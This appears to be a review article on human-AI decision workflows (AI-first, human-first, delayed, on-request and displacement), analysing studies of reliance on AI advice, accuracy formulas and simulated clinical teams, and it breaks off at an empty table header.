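# Workflows that make people think before and after seeing AI advice: order, delay and second opinions in human-AI decisions

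## The workflows, and why designers slow decisions down

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system advises on a case and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied it in medicine, accounting, lending and other fields. Every such decision follows a workflow, which sets who judges the case first, when the advice appears and what happens if the person and the AI disagree. The same AI system can be used in quite different workflows, and the choice of workflow affects how many errors reach the final decision.

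Some workflows require people to judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, to wait for the advice, or to ask for it. Designers add these steps because people sometimes accept wrong AI advice without looking at it closely. The evidence on whether the steps help is mixed. When people commit to an answer first, they are often less likely to follow wrong advice, but several studies of professionals find equal or better accuracy when the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

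"Double and slow thinking" is a loose label for what the designers of these workflows want people to do. Double thinking means judging the same case twice, once without the AI's advice and once with it. Slow thinking means reasoning with deliberate effort rather than relying on quick intuition. A workflow can produce one without the other, since a doctor can make two hasty judgements in less time than one careful one.

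### One X-ray, five workflows

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether an X-ray of a patient's spine shows a fracture. An AI system has analysed the same image, and its output is "fracture".

In an AI-first workflow, the image and the AI's answer appear together. The doctor may also see a confidence score, or a coloured patch over the suspect vertebra. She looks at all of it and enters one diagnosis. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) calls this traditional support, and other papers call it concurrent. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) call the usual format of the advice "oracular", meaning a single authoritative recommendation, often with a persuasive explanation.

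In a human-first workflow, the doctor first sees only the X-ray and enters a provisional judgement, such as "no fracture". She sees the AI's answer, "fracture", only after that, and then keeps her judgement or changes it. She therefore judges each X-ray twice. Other names for this workflow include sequential, update, silent and second-opinion. Cabitza and colleagues classify it under inhibition, and the medical study *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) calls it serial.

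In a workflow that delays the advice, the doctor doesn't record her own answer first. The image opens beside an empty panel, and the AI's answer appears there after a fixed number of seconds. The doctor can use that time to form her own view, but the record of the case won't show whether she did.

With advice on request, the AI's answer appears only when the user presses a button. A doctor who feels sure may never press it, and then the AI cannot correct her confident mistakes. A doctor who presses it immediately on every case is effectively using an AI-first workflow. *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* (La Rosa and Beretta, 2025) groups the wait, the request and the second opinion as ways to encourage people to think for themselves before they deal with the system.

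Displacement is the least familiar of the five workflows. The doctor enters a diagnosis, such as "no fracture", and never learns the AI's answer. Software compares the two answers and accepts the diagnosis if they match. If they differ, a second doctor reads the X-ray without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority of the three answers decides. When there are only two possible answers, the majority always matches the second doctor's reading. The AI's role is to select which cases get a second reading, and neither doctor reconsiders a case they have already read.

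Displacement also requires fewer human readings than it might seem. In the four medical datasets that Cabitza and colleagues analysed, the AI and the first reader agreed on between 61% and 74% of cases. At those rates, a hundred X-rays would need between 126 and 139 human readings, compared with 200 in a human-first workflow. However, a second doctor has to be available. The idea of displacement comes from the design researcher James Pierce, whose framework covers ways of limiting people's contact with a technology. It also includes the two extremes that serve as baselines in such comparisons: foreclosure, where doctors work without any AI, and replacement, where the AI decides alone.

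### Why slowing down might work, and why it might not

Designers slow decisions down because they worry about automation bias, the tendency to make mistakes because automated advice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) links this bias to complacency and to a belief that the system is better than its user. Designers also worry about anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees. If the first answer on the screen is "fracture", the doctor may look for signs of a fracture and stop once she finds one that seems good enough.

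The usual psychological explanation draws on dual-process theory, which holds that reasoning involves two types of process. Type 1 processes are fast, autonomous and intuitive, while Type 2 processes are slow and reflective, and use up limited mental resources. Daniel Kahneman called them System 1 and System 2. In these terms, a doctor who accepts "fracture" at a glance has relied on Type 1 processing, and a designer who slows her down hopes that Type 2 processing will take over. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes a proposal by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave for a "System 3", on the ground that the older framework assumed all thinking happens inside the human mind.

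Justifying that hope requires explaining what starts Type 2 processing, and for a long time dual-process theory had no good explanation. A common claim, that Type 2 processes monitor the output of Type 1 processes and step in when something looks wrong, was circular because analysis would already have to be running in order to start itself. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) proposed a non-circular explanation in *What makes us think?*.

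Their standard example is a puzzle. A study tested 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and Paul is a participant chosen at random. He lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely a nurse or a doctor? The description suggests a doctor, but Paul is far more likely to be a nurse because nearly all the participants are. Most people go with the description. Earlier research had found that people take longer over this version than over one in which the numbers and the description agree, even when they give the stereotyped answer, so they seem to notice the conflict at some level.

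Pennycook and colleagues divide what happens into stages:

1. The problem cues one or more intuitive answers. They can arise in parallel, and some come to mind faster than others.
2. The mind monitors for conflict between these answers. If there is no conflict, or if the person fails to notice it, the fastest answer goes through with only cursory analysis.
3. A noticed conflict triggers more substantial Type 2 thinking, which can take two forms. In rationalization the person looks for reasons to support the first answer without seriously considering the alternative. In decoupling the person suppresses the first answer and adopts another.

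To test this, they built a quick version of the puzzle that replaced the long description with a single trait. In the first experiment, 62 students worked through 132 such problems. A student might read that someone was "kind" and came from a group made up almost entirely of politicians, with a few nannies. They treated longer response times as a sign of extra analysis. Across four experiments, the results supported the predictions that detecting a conflict and overriding an intuition are separable sources of analytic thinking, and that people sometimes fail to detect the conflict at all.

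In the X-ray example, the model suggests a reason for the doctor to record a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's. In the AI-first workflow, she sees the AI's "fracture" along with the image, which may shape her first intuition and leave her with no independent judgement to compare it with. If she has already recorded "no fracture", as in the human-first workflow, she can easily notice that the AI disagrees. This extrapolates from the model, which describes competition between intuitions that a single problem cues in one person, and the experiments included no outside adviser.

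Even if the extrapolation holds, a doctor who sees the disagreement in the third stage may either reopen the question or go back to the image to collect reasons why she was right. Pennycook and colleagues connect rationalization to research on motivated reasoning, where extra thought can strengthen a belief that matters to the person. A diagnosis that a doctor has just entered under her own name seems a good candidate for such a belief. If she uses the third stage to defend it, the workflow would have anchored her on her own answer instead of the AI's.

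*Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues, found that people who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether or not it was accurate. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. This looks more like attachment to their first answer than better scrutiny of the advice. A human-first workflow also doesn't help much when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to notice.

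### Advisers, forcing steps and the case for friction

Committing to a first answer and adding a step that interrupts a decision both predate AI. Psychologists have long studied how people use advice from other people in a judge-advisor system, where an adviser makes a recommendation and a judge makes the decision. In many of these experiments, the judge gives an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the distance the judge moves divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, hears "300" and settles on 230 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Researchers often find that people lean too heavily on their own first estimate. Raees and Papangelis describe how research on AI advice has adopted this arrangement, with the AI as adviser.

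Researchers have used the human-first workflow to measure the effect of advice, which required a first estimate for comparison, rather than to improve the decision. The old finding about how much weight people give their own estimates also gives reason to expect that this workflow will make people reject some good advice.

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry, in *Cognitive Forcing Strategies in Clinical Decisionmaking* (2003), encouraged doctors to pause deliberately at points where diagnosis tends to go wrong. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture can make a habit of looking for a second before closing the case. Doctors learn to do this themselves, but designers of AI systems have built such steps into the interface, where users have less choice about them. Natali (2024), in *Frictional AI. Designing Desirable Inefficiencies in Decision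 Support Systems for Knowledge Work*, lists checklists, delayed recommendations and longer waiting times as examples. Experiments on these steps have found reductions in over-reliance, but also drawbacks for users.

Cabitza and Natali (2022) argue in *Open, Multiple, Adjunct. Decision Support at the Time of Relational AI* that removing friction, meaning anything that slows the user down, is a mistake in software for expert decisions, although most software design tries to do it. They warn that if an AI removes every difficulty, its users may gradually lose skill, and with it the autonomy, intuition and accountability that people value most in a decision-maker. They also argue that it is easier to change how people approach AI advice than to make the AI itself ever more explainable or ethical.

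They call their remedy adjunction. The AI moves into the background and offers a second opinion only after a person or small team has made an official, registered decision and taken ultimate responsibility for it. The system may slow people down on purpose, or even make a task cumbersome. The aim of these "programmed inefficiencies" is "constructive distrust", a readiness to question the output and look for more conclusive proof.

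Adjunction is one of the features Cabitza and Natali want from decision support. Several others create friction through the content of the advice: a cautious system withholds its answer when its confidence is low, a vague one offers several plausible answers, and an analogical one shows similar past cases. Natali later grouped such ideas into four "frictional" protocols: cautious, comparative, judicial (where the system presents conflicting views) and adjunct. Only the adjunct protocol concerns the order and timing of the decision.

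Much of this case does not depend on accuracy. A hospital might accept a workflow that is no more accurate, or even slightly less, if it keeps doctors able to read X-rays when the AI fails. This is reasonable, but there is much less evidence for the claims about skill than for the claims about reliance. Cabitza and Natali wrote a short position paper with no experiment of its own. Natali planned to investigate deskilling through the literature and qualitative studies, because a direct experiment would take too long and raise ethical problems. Cabitza and colleagues rate each workflow's risk of deskilling, but they describe the ratings as deliberately qualitative, general indications to weigh alongside accuracy. Roughly, they advise choosing the workflow with the lower risk when two are about equally accurate.

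The objections to friction are mostly practical. Organisations usually buy AI to work faster, and friction reduces the time it saves. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) makes this objection and adds that prompts to reason independently assume the user needs help to think critically, which experienced professionals may find undermining. Some of them already slow down without prompting. INSEAD Knowledge describes clinicians who pause, reorder their steps or hold off accepting the AI's output until they can reconcile it with what they see. La Rosa and Beretta, who are sympathetic to friction, warn that it can frustrate people, can stop working as they get used to it, and may do harm in time-critical settings. They also point out that most of the research concerns one person and one AI in a controlled setting. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025)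 argues that clinical designs offering a second opinion tend to disappoint outside the laboratory, on both effort and accuracy.

### Why less over-reliance can mean more errors

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

A workflow could do exactly what its designers intended and still lower accuracy. Suppose, in an invented example, that a doctor reads 100 spinal X-rays under each of two workflows, and the AI gives the right diagnosis for 80 of them. There are only two possible diagnoses, so the doctor is always right when she rejects wrong advice.

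| Outcome in 100 invented cases | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor follows it | 76 | 64 |
| AI right, doctor rejects it (under-reliance) | 4 | 16 |
| AI wrong, doctor follows it (over-reliance) | 12 | 6 |
| AI wrong, doctor rejects it | 8 | 14 |
| Correct diagnoses | 84 | 78 |

The human-first workflow cuts over-reliance from 12 cases to 6, but it adds 12 cases of under-reliance, so the doctor makes 6 fewer correct diagnoses. The workflow would look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance.

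The trouble is that right advice is so much more common than wrong advice. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the share of wrong advice that the doctor follows and *u* the share of right advice that she rejects. Her final accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

With *a* at 0.8, a one-point rise in *u* cancels out a four-point fall in *o*. In the table, *o* falls by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, but *u* rises by 15, from 5% to 20%, so overall accuracy drops. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, *o* would have to fall by 19 points to offset each one-point rise in *u*. With a weak AI, the result can reverse. If the AI is right in only 60 of the 100 cases and the doctor's rates stay the same, the AI-first workflow gives 73 correct diagnoses and the human-first workflow gives 76. Whether to make people commit first therefore depends partly on how good the AI is, and a result from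 an experiment with a poor AI may not hold for a good one.

The table's count of over-reliance can also include mistakes that the advice did not cause. Suppose that in the human-first column the doctor's provisional judgements were right for 75 X-rays: 60 of the 80 where the AI was right, and 15 of the 20 where it was wrong. In the other five of those 20, she had independently made the same mistake as the AI. The table counts these five as over-reliance, along with a sixth case in which the advice did cause the mistake by leading her to give up a correct answer.

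Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simpler way of counting, which the reviewers call the traditional view. Another ten used what they call the appropriateness view, which covers only cases where the provisional judgement and the advice differ. Its first measure, relative AI reliance, is how often the person switches when they started out wrong and the AI was right. The invented doctor switched in 4 of 20 such cases, or 20%, so she rejected most of the advice that would have corrected her. The second measure, relative self-reliance, is how often the person holds firm when they started out right and the AI was wrong. She did so in 14 of 15 cases, or 93%.

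The remaining two experiments used a dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. Cabitza and colleagues use another measure of appropriate reliance, which also counts some changes in confidence. If the doctor and the AI agree on a correct answer and she becomes more confident, that counts in her favour even though her diagnosis stays the same. Because papers measure "appropriate reliance" differently, their figures for it are often not comparable.

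The finer measures also need a provisional judgement, which people never give in an AI-first workflow. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used the two-step procedure and only 4 used the concurrent one (some used both). Much of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore comes from people working human-first. Final accuracy is the only measure that applies equally to every workflow, and it should be considered together with time and effort.

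### An untested design from accounting

Specifying a workflow of this kind is much easier than finding out how it affects people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) provides a careful example. Its four-stage protocol is for accountants who work with a large language model (an AI system that produces text) on questions such as whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business.

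In the first stage, the interface hides the model's panel while the accountant records an independent estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. In the second, the panel shows the model's proposed conclusion, a rationale with a source for each claim, and a list of missing information and unresolved assumptions. In the third, the accountant rates agreement with the model on a seven-point scale and writes down what evidence is missing from either analysis and where the reasoning differs. In the last, the accountant signs a final conclusion, which goes on file with everything recorded earlier.

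Each stage is meant to address a known problem. The estimate should guard against anchoring on the AI, and the written questions against automation bias. But Huang and colleagues say explicitly that these are intended effects, which nobody has measured. They note that an initial human error can itself become an anchor, and that people can end up completing the written checks without thinking. They used synthetic records to check that software could verify the order of the steps, and they compared how two coders classified 20 constructed cases. They did not test whether accountants reach better judgements under the protocol.

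Huang and colleagues also outline a future experiment with four conditions, ranging from no AI advice to advice with required verification and an optional exchange with the model. Every participant would record an independent estimate before seeing anything else. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment could therefore show whether the later checks help, but not whether the accountant should make an estimate first.

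## Formulas and simulations of who judges when

Testing each workflow on a hospital's own doctors would take time and money. Cabitza and colleagues argue that three numbers are enough to estimate how accurate each workflow will be, and they turned their formulas into a chart, the "choice nomogram", from which a hospital can read off the best option. The formula for displacement works fairly well, but the one for the human-first workflow works badly, and the reason helps explain when that workflow disappoints.

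### Three numbers and three formulas

*H* is the doctors' average accuracy without AI, *A* is the AI's accuracy, and *R* is the doctors' appropriate reliance on the AI's advice. All three lie between 0 and 1.

In a study of knee MRI scans with 14 radiologists, *H* was 0.76, *A* was 0.80 and *R* was 0.27. Suppose these radiologists read 1,000 scans, each either normal or abnormal. If their mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's mistakes, the scans divide up as follows:

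- The doctor and the AI are both right on *HA* of the scans, or 608.
- Only the doctor is right on *H*(1 − *A*), or 152.
- Only the AI is right on (1 − *H*)*A*, or 192.
- Both are wrong on the remaining 48.

The doctor and the AI therefore disagree on 344 scans, and the human-first and displacement workflows differ in who settles them.

In the human-first workflow, the doctor settles them herself after seeing the AI's answer:

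human-first accuracy = *HA* + [*H*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*)*A*]*R*

The first term covers the scans that the doctor and the AI both got right from the start. The formula assumes that a doctor never changes her answer when she learns that the AI agrees with her. The square brackets contain the disagreements, and *R* is the share of them that she gets right in the end. For the knee scans, 608 plus 27% of 344 gives 701 correct diagnoses, or 70%.

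In displacement, a second doctor settles the disagreements without knowing about them:

displacement accuracy = *HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

The second term covers scans on which the first doctor was wrong, the AI was right and the second doctor agreed with the AI. The third covers scans on which the first doctor was right, the AI was wrong and the second doctor agreed with the first. The second doctor is right on about 76% of the 344 disputed scans, or 261, so the total is 869, or 87%.

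The formula for the AI-first workflow is much cruder:

AI-first accuracy = max(*R*, *A*)

The reasoning is that a doctor who accepts all the AI's advice will be as accurate as the AI (*A*), while a doctor who judges the advice well will reach at least *R*. For the knee scans, *A* is larger, so the estimate is 80%.

For *n* cases, AI-first needs *n* human judgements, human-first 2*n*, and displacement *n* plus one per disagreement, or 1,344 for these 1,000 scans.

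Cabitza and colleagues then compared the estimates with their observations. Displacement reached 87%, the same as the formula's estimate. The human-first workflow reached 77%, compared with an estimated 70%, and AI-first reached 84%, compared with an estimated 80%.

### What displacement gains from a second doctor

The formulas for human-first and displacement are nearly the same. Both start from *HA* and add a share of the disagreements, which is *R* in the human-first workflow and *H* in displacement. So in this model, the choice between them depends on who is more likely to be right about a disputed case, the first doctor after she has seen the AI's answer or another doctor who has seen only the scan.

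The displacement formula also equals *H* + *H*(1 − *H*)(2*A* − 1). The second term is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. An AI that is less accurate than the doctors can therefore make them more accurate, because its disagreements direct a second doctor to cases that may need one. In an example from Cabitza and colleagues, doctors who are right 85% of the time could reach 90% with an AI that is right only about 70% of the time.

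Displacement can do worse than a very good AI working alone, since two doctors can outvote the AI when it is right. With doctors at 0.76, displacement beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below about 0.91. This limit falls quickly with weaker doctors, and at an *H* of 0.54 it is about 0.58. In the study of electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), the participants' accuracy was 0.54 and the AI's was 0.70, which is above the limit. Displacement reached only 63%, seven points less than the AI alone.

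Displacement also has an advantage unrelated to order, because it uses two doctors and an AI while the human-first workflow uses one doctor and an AI. If a third doctor with the same accuracy replaced the AI in the knee study, the formula would still give 85%. So most of the gain over a single doctor's 76% would come from voting among several independent readers, whether or not one is an AI.

### The formulas against four sets of data

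Besides the knee scans, the data came from 44 medical professionals reading ECGs, 16 orthopaedists looking for fractures in spinal X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees diagnosing short endoscopy videos of the bowel. The table compares the accuracy calculated from the formulas with the accuracy observed.

| Study | *H* | *A* | *R* | Human-first, formula | Human-first, observed | Displacement, formula | Displacement, observed |
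|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ECG | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Endoscopy | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Cabitza and colleagues correctly report that their estimates were off by less than 5 points, but that figure covers only the most accurate workflow in each study, which was displacement in three of them and AI-first for the ECGs. The displacement formula is close in all four studies. The human-first formula is right only for endoscopy. It is 7 points too low for the knee scans, 12 too high for the ECGs and 11 too low for the X-rays.

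The paper also gives the endoscopy AI's accuracy as 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 in different places, and its printed estimate of 86% for AI-first on the ECGs doesn't match the *R* of 0.84 in its table. Neither inconsistency in the inputs is large enough to explain errors of 11 or 12 points.

The chart identified the most accurate workflow every time. But a hospital would often also want to know how the other workflows compare, because the best one may be too expensive or need a second doctor who isn't available. For the X-rays, the formulas ranked human-first last, below doctors alone and the AI alone. In fact, human-first finished one point behind displacement, a difference that was not statistically significant. A hospital that trusted the chart would have ruled out a good option. The X-ray and endoscopy studies had no AI-first condition, so nobody knows whether displacement would have been more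 accurate than AI-first there.

### Why the human-first formula fails

The trouble lies in *R*. In the formula, *R* has to be a conditional probability: given that the doctor and the AI disagree, how likely is the final answer to be right? But Cabitza and colleagues define it as a sum of four joint probabilities, each a share of all cases:

1. The doctor was wrong, the AI was right, and the final answer is right.
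2. The doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the final answer is right.
3. Everyone was right throughout, and the doctor became more confident.
4. Everyone was wrong throughout, and the doctor became less confident.

Only the first two involve a disagreement. The changes in confidence don't measure how the doctor handles disagreements, which is all the formula uses *R* for. In the ECG study, the participants and the AI disagreed on 39% of cases. Since *R* was 0.84, at least 0.45 of it must have come from cases on which they agreed. Using this *R* in the formula amounts to assuming that the participants settled 84% of their disagreements correctly.

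A better figure comes from keeping the rest of the formula and using the observed accuracy to calculate what share of disagreements the doctors must have settled correctly.

| Study | *R* as reported | Share of disagreements settled correctly, worked backwards | Accuracy of a second doctor (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| ECG | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
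| Endoscopy | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

These shares fit the observed rankings. Where a second doctor without the AI's answer was much more likely to be right than the first doctor after seeing it, as with the knee scans and endoscopy, displacement did clearly better. For the X-rays, the two doctors were almost equally likely to be right, and the workflows performed about the same. For the ECGs, the first doctor was slightly more likely to be right, and human-first beat displacement by 3 points.

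The shares also roughly indicate how much the doctors gained from the advice. A radiologist who never changed her mind about a knee scan would have been right in 44% of disagreements, and one who always adopted the AI's answer would have been right in 56%. The radiologists were right in 47%, so either they rarely changed their minds or their good and bad changes nearly cancelled out. With the X-rays, either policy would have been right in about 50% of disagreements. The orthopaedists were right in 78%, so they could evidently tell good advice from bad.

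In the other three studies, doctors working human-first were less accurate than the AI alone: 77% against 80% for the knee scans, 66% against 70% for the ECGs, and 80% against 82% for endoscopy. These results are consistent with people rejecting too much good advice once they have committed to an answer, although accuracy figures alone can't show why they rejected it.

Replacing *R* with the right conditional probability would correct the formula but make it much less useful. To measure how doctors settle disagreements, a hospital has to pilot the human-first workflow, which Cabitza and colleagues recommend as the best way to estimate *R*. After the pilot, the hospital knows how accurate that workflow is and doesn't need a formula for it. It can also use the doctors' provisional judgements to estimate displacement.

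The pilot can't provide the accuracy of the AI-first workflow, and max(*R*, *A*) is a weak substitute. A doctor who overrules a lot of right advice can easily end up less accurate than the AI, so max(*R*, *A*) isn't the lower limit the paper describes. *R* isn't a lower limit either, because its fourth part counts cases in which the final answer is wrong.

### Shared mistakes

These calculations all assume that the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently. Cabitza and colleagues call this reasonable because the doctor gives her first answer before seeing the AI's. That stops the AI from influencing her, but their mistakes can still be correlated, for example when a blurred image misleads both.

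The agreement rates can be used to check whether the participants and the AI made mistakes independently. If they had, they would have agreed on 52% of the ECGs, but they agreed on 61%. In endoscopy, the expected agreement was 68% and the actual agreement was 74%. The two figures were close for the knee scans (66% expected, 68% actual), and agreement on the X-rays was lower than expected (66% expected, 61% actual).

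When there are two possible answers, and *H* and *A* stay the same, half of any extra agreement is agreement on a wrong answer. Displacement closes those cases immediately, so no second doctor sees them. The human-first workflow doesn't catch them either, but the displacement formula depends most heavily on independence, because it assumes the second doctor is independent too. It also assumes that her accuracy on disputed cases is *H*, the same as on ordinary ones. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so she may well do worse on them.

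An older study gives some idea of the size of the problem. In *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021) asked 12 radiologists to read 427 knee MRIs and trained two neural networks on other scans from the same collection. They dropped the best and worst radiologists as outliers, and the remaining ten averaged 80.8% accuracy. The weaker network, at 81.7%, was the second reader in every team, so simple majority voting here was the same as the displacement workflow. The formula gives 91% with these inputs, but the teams averaged 87.7%. The teams gained about 7 points over a single radiologist instead of the 10 that independent mistakes would have produced.

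A gain of 7 points is still large. It also put the teams ahead of the stronger network, which scored 84.5% alone and was more accurate than any of the ten radiologists. The researchers presented this as support for the first half of "Kasparov's law", a remark by the chess champion Garry Kasparov about tournaments in which people and computers could team up in any combination. The law says that weak humans with a machine and a better process beat a strong machine, and that they also beat strong humans with a machine and an inferior process.

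The researchers compared teams drawn from the five least accurate radiologists with teams drawn from the five most accurate. Individual accuracy differed by about 3 percentage points between the two groups. With majority voting, the weaker teams reached 87.0% accuracy and the stronger teams 88.2%. When the stronger teams instead let the more confident of two readers decide, their accuracy fell to 83.8%, below that of the weaker teams with majority voting.

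Overall accuracy, however, doesn't show the trade-off between missed injuries and false alarms. The stronger network missed about 5 of every 100 abnormal knees and raised a false alarm on about 24 of every 100 normal ones. Majority voting missed 17 and raised 9 false alarms. Accepting more misses for fewer false alarms may be reasonable for a knee injury, but probably not for a disease where a missed case can be fatal. The same study tested a rule better suited to such diseases, which counts a scan as normal only if both the radiologist and the weaker network classify it as normal. This rule missed about 5 of every 100 abnormal knees, with an overall accuracy of 81.3%. The formulas for the three workflows weight every error equally, so they can't help with this choice.

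### Simulated teams

Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement using answers that doctors had already recorded; no doctor in any of these studies worked under it. Their program picked a participant and a case at random and compared that participant's provisional judgement with the AI's answer. If the two differed, it used another random participant's answer to the same case. It repeated this many times and counted the correct results.

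This is a sensible way to get a first estimate, and it needs no extra work from doctors. But it assumes that people would judge cases the same way if they knew how the workflow operated. A first doctor who knows that software will catch some of her mistakes might take less care. A second doctor isn't supposed to know about any disagreement, but if she receives only disputed cases, she will soon realize that they are disputed. A hospital could hide which cases are disputed by mixing them with ordinary first readings, but the simulation doesn't show how well that would work.

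The reported confidence interval for displacement is also hard to interpret, because the researchers calculated it from the number of simulated draws. A longer simulation narrows the interval without adding any doctors or cases. The X-ray study had only 18 images, and the AI, with an accuracy of 78%, was wrong about four of them. The displacement figure for X-rays therefore depends heavily on whether those four were easy or hard for people.

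The follow-up has the same weakness. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026) simulated nine displacement protocols with 16 radiologists and an artificial AI, again for spinal fractures on X-rays. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fractures detected and the share of healthy spines correctly cleared. The best protocols reached up to 97% with the stronger radiologists and 92% with the weaker ones. The weaker radiologists improved consistently, while the stronger ones gained little and sometimes got worse.

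An earlier workshop paper describes the rules in detail. Papale, Lopiano and colleagues, in *Validating Kasparov’s Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis*, had each radiologist read 18 X-rays and set the AI's accuracy at 0.89. Simple majority voting, the rule that had done so well with the knee scans, reached 0.82, which was worse than the AI alone. Three other rules did best, at 0.91 to 0.92:

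- Under the accuracy-oriented rule, three readers judge the case. If one dissents, the program compares the dissenter's accuracy with the average accuracy of the other two, and the higher figure wins.
- The confidence-oriented rule works in the same way but compares confidence.
- The presumptuous rule needs only two readers. If both are accurate enough, the more confident one decides, and otherwise the more accurate one does.

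The accuracy-oriented rule compares average accuracies, so one accurate reader can overrule two others. In the 2021 study, Cabitza and colleagues had tried weighting each vote by the reader's accuracy, but this gave the same result as simple majority voting because any two readers together outweighed a third. With averages, an AI that is right 89% of the time always overrules two radiologists who are both less accurate. For weaker radiologists, the rule therefore comes close to letting the AI decide alone, and its result of 92% isn't far from the 89% that the AI would have scored by itself. The gain may come less from good coordination than the name of the law suggests.

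Papale and colleagues describe no separate set of X-rays for measuring each radiologist's accuracy. If they used the same 18, the program relied on information that a hospital wouldn't have when a new patient arrived. They also labelled protocols "superior" or "inferior" based on their performance in the simulation, then found that weak clinicians with superior protocols beat strong clinicians with inferior ones. Sorting the protocols by their results first makes that outcome much more likely, so it isn't much of a test of Kasparov's law. They acknowledge the reliance on simulation and the small dataset, and call for validation in real clinical settings.

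Letting the more confident reader decide was among the worst rules for the knee scans and among the best for the X-rays. However, the later X-ray rule also took accuracy into account, and the AI in that study had simulated confidence scores that matched how often it was right. Real systems can be confident and wrong, so a hospital would need to check how well its AI's confidence matches its accuracy before adopting such a rule.

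### When one finishes and the other carries on

Going "first" means something different when a job has many steps. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) models a person and an AI who each handle part of a sequence of small decisions. Whoever goes second uses some of the earlier decisions as a starting point. Neither advises the other on a single case or revises an earlier answer.

Each decision in the model is either good (1) or bad (0). The simulated person or AI averages recent decisions, and the next decision is good if the average is at least 0.5. The only difference is that the AI weights these decisions equally, while the person gives more weight to the latest ones. After the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the AI's average is 3/5, or 0.6, so its next decision is good. The person's weights run from 1 for the oldest decision to 5 for the newest, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3)/15,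 or 0.4, and the next decision is bad.

This makes the simulated AI steady, so it continues whatever run of decisions it takes over, good or bad. The person recovers from a bad run more easily but also loses a good one more easily. In Sen and Jakkaraju's model, joint results were best when the AI followed a person who had done well. When the person had done badly, an AI that ignored the past and decided at random did better than the steady one. When the AI went first, the person used only a small part of what it had produced.

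The researchers acknowledge that the main result follows almost directly from the rule they gave the AI. The scoring also contributes to the result, because they class a person as high-performing when that person's own decisions turned out well, and those decisions make up half of the joint score. They also acknowledge that real AI systems don't update by taking equal-weighted averages, and that the model could equally describe any two decision-makers who differ in how much they favour recent events.

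They added a small test with real data on 33,860 company mergers and acquisitions. The task was to use earlier deals to predict how share prices would react when later deals were announced. In the expert-first version, the researchers chose a few variables from theory, and a statistical method then refined the model. In the machine-first version, the method searched all the available variables and their combinations, and an automatic filter stood in for a manager picking the most useful ones. Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted reactions to later deals better than the filtered machine-first model.

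The differences were tiny. Every model did worse than predicting the past average, by about 0.17% for the expert-first models and 0.19% for the machine-first one, and only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant. No one in the test made decisions with an AI. The results give some support to the idea that an expert should frame a problem before a machine searches for solutions. But they don't show whether a doctor should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because in that workflow the doctor gets the case back and can change her mind.

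## Online experiments on deciding before seeing AI advice

Researchers can isolate the effect of order by giving everyone the same cases and the same AI advice, and randomly choosing who has to answer before seeing the advice. Online platforms suit this design because hundreds of people can take part and the tasks need no professional training. But few experiments use it, since most studies of reliance on AI have everyone answer first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, could compare advice from one AI with advice from several, but it had no group that saw the advice before answering.

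### Small gains in predicting risk

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) includes an early comparison of the two orders. Green and Chen recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group of 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Another 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases and estimated a probability for each in steps of ten percentage points. The advice came from statistical models that Green and Chen had trained on past cases and that were about as accurate as similar existing tools.

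Participants were randomly assigned to one of six conditions. In the three relevant to order, they either never saw the algorithm's estimate, saw it beside the profile (AI-first), or made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then estimated again (human-first). Each prediction scored 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, a predicted 30% risk of default would score 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if they defaulted.

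| Average score | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
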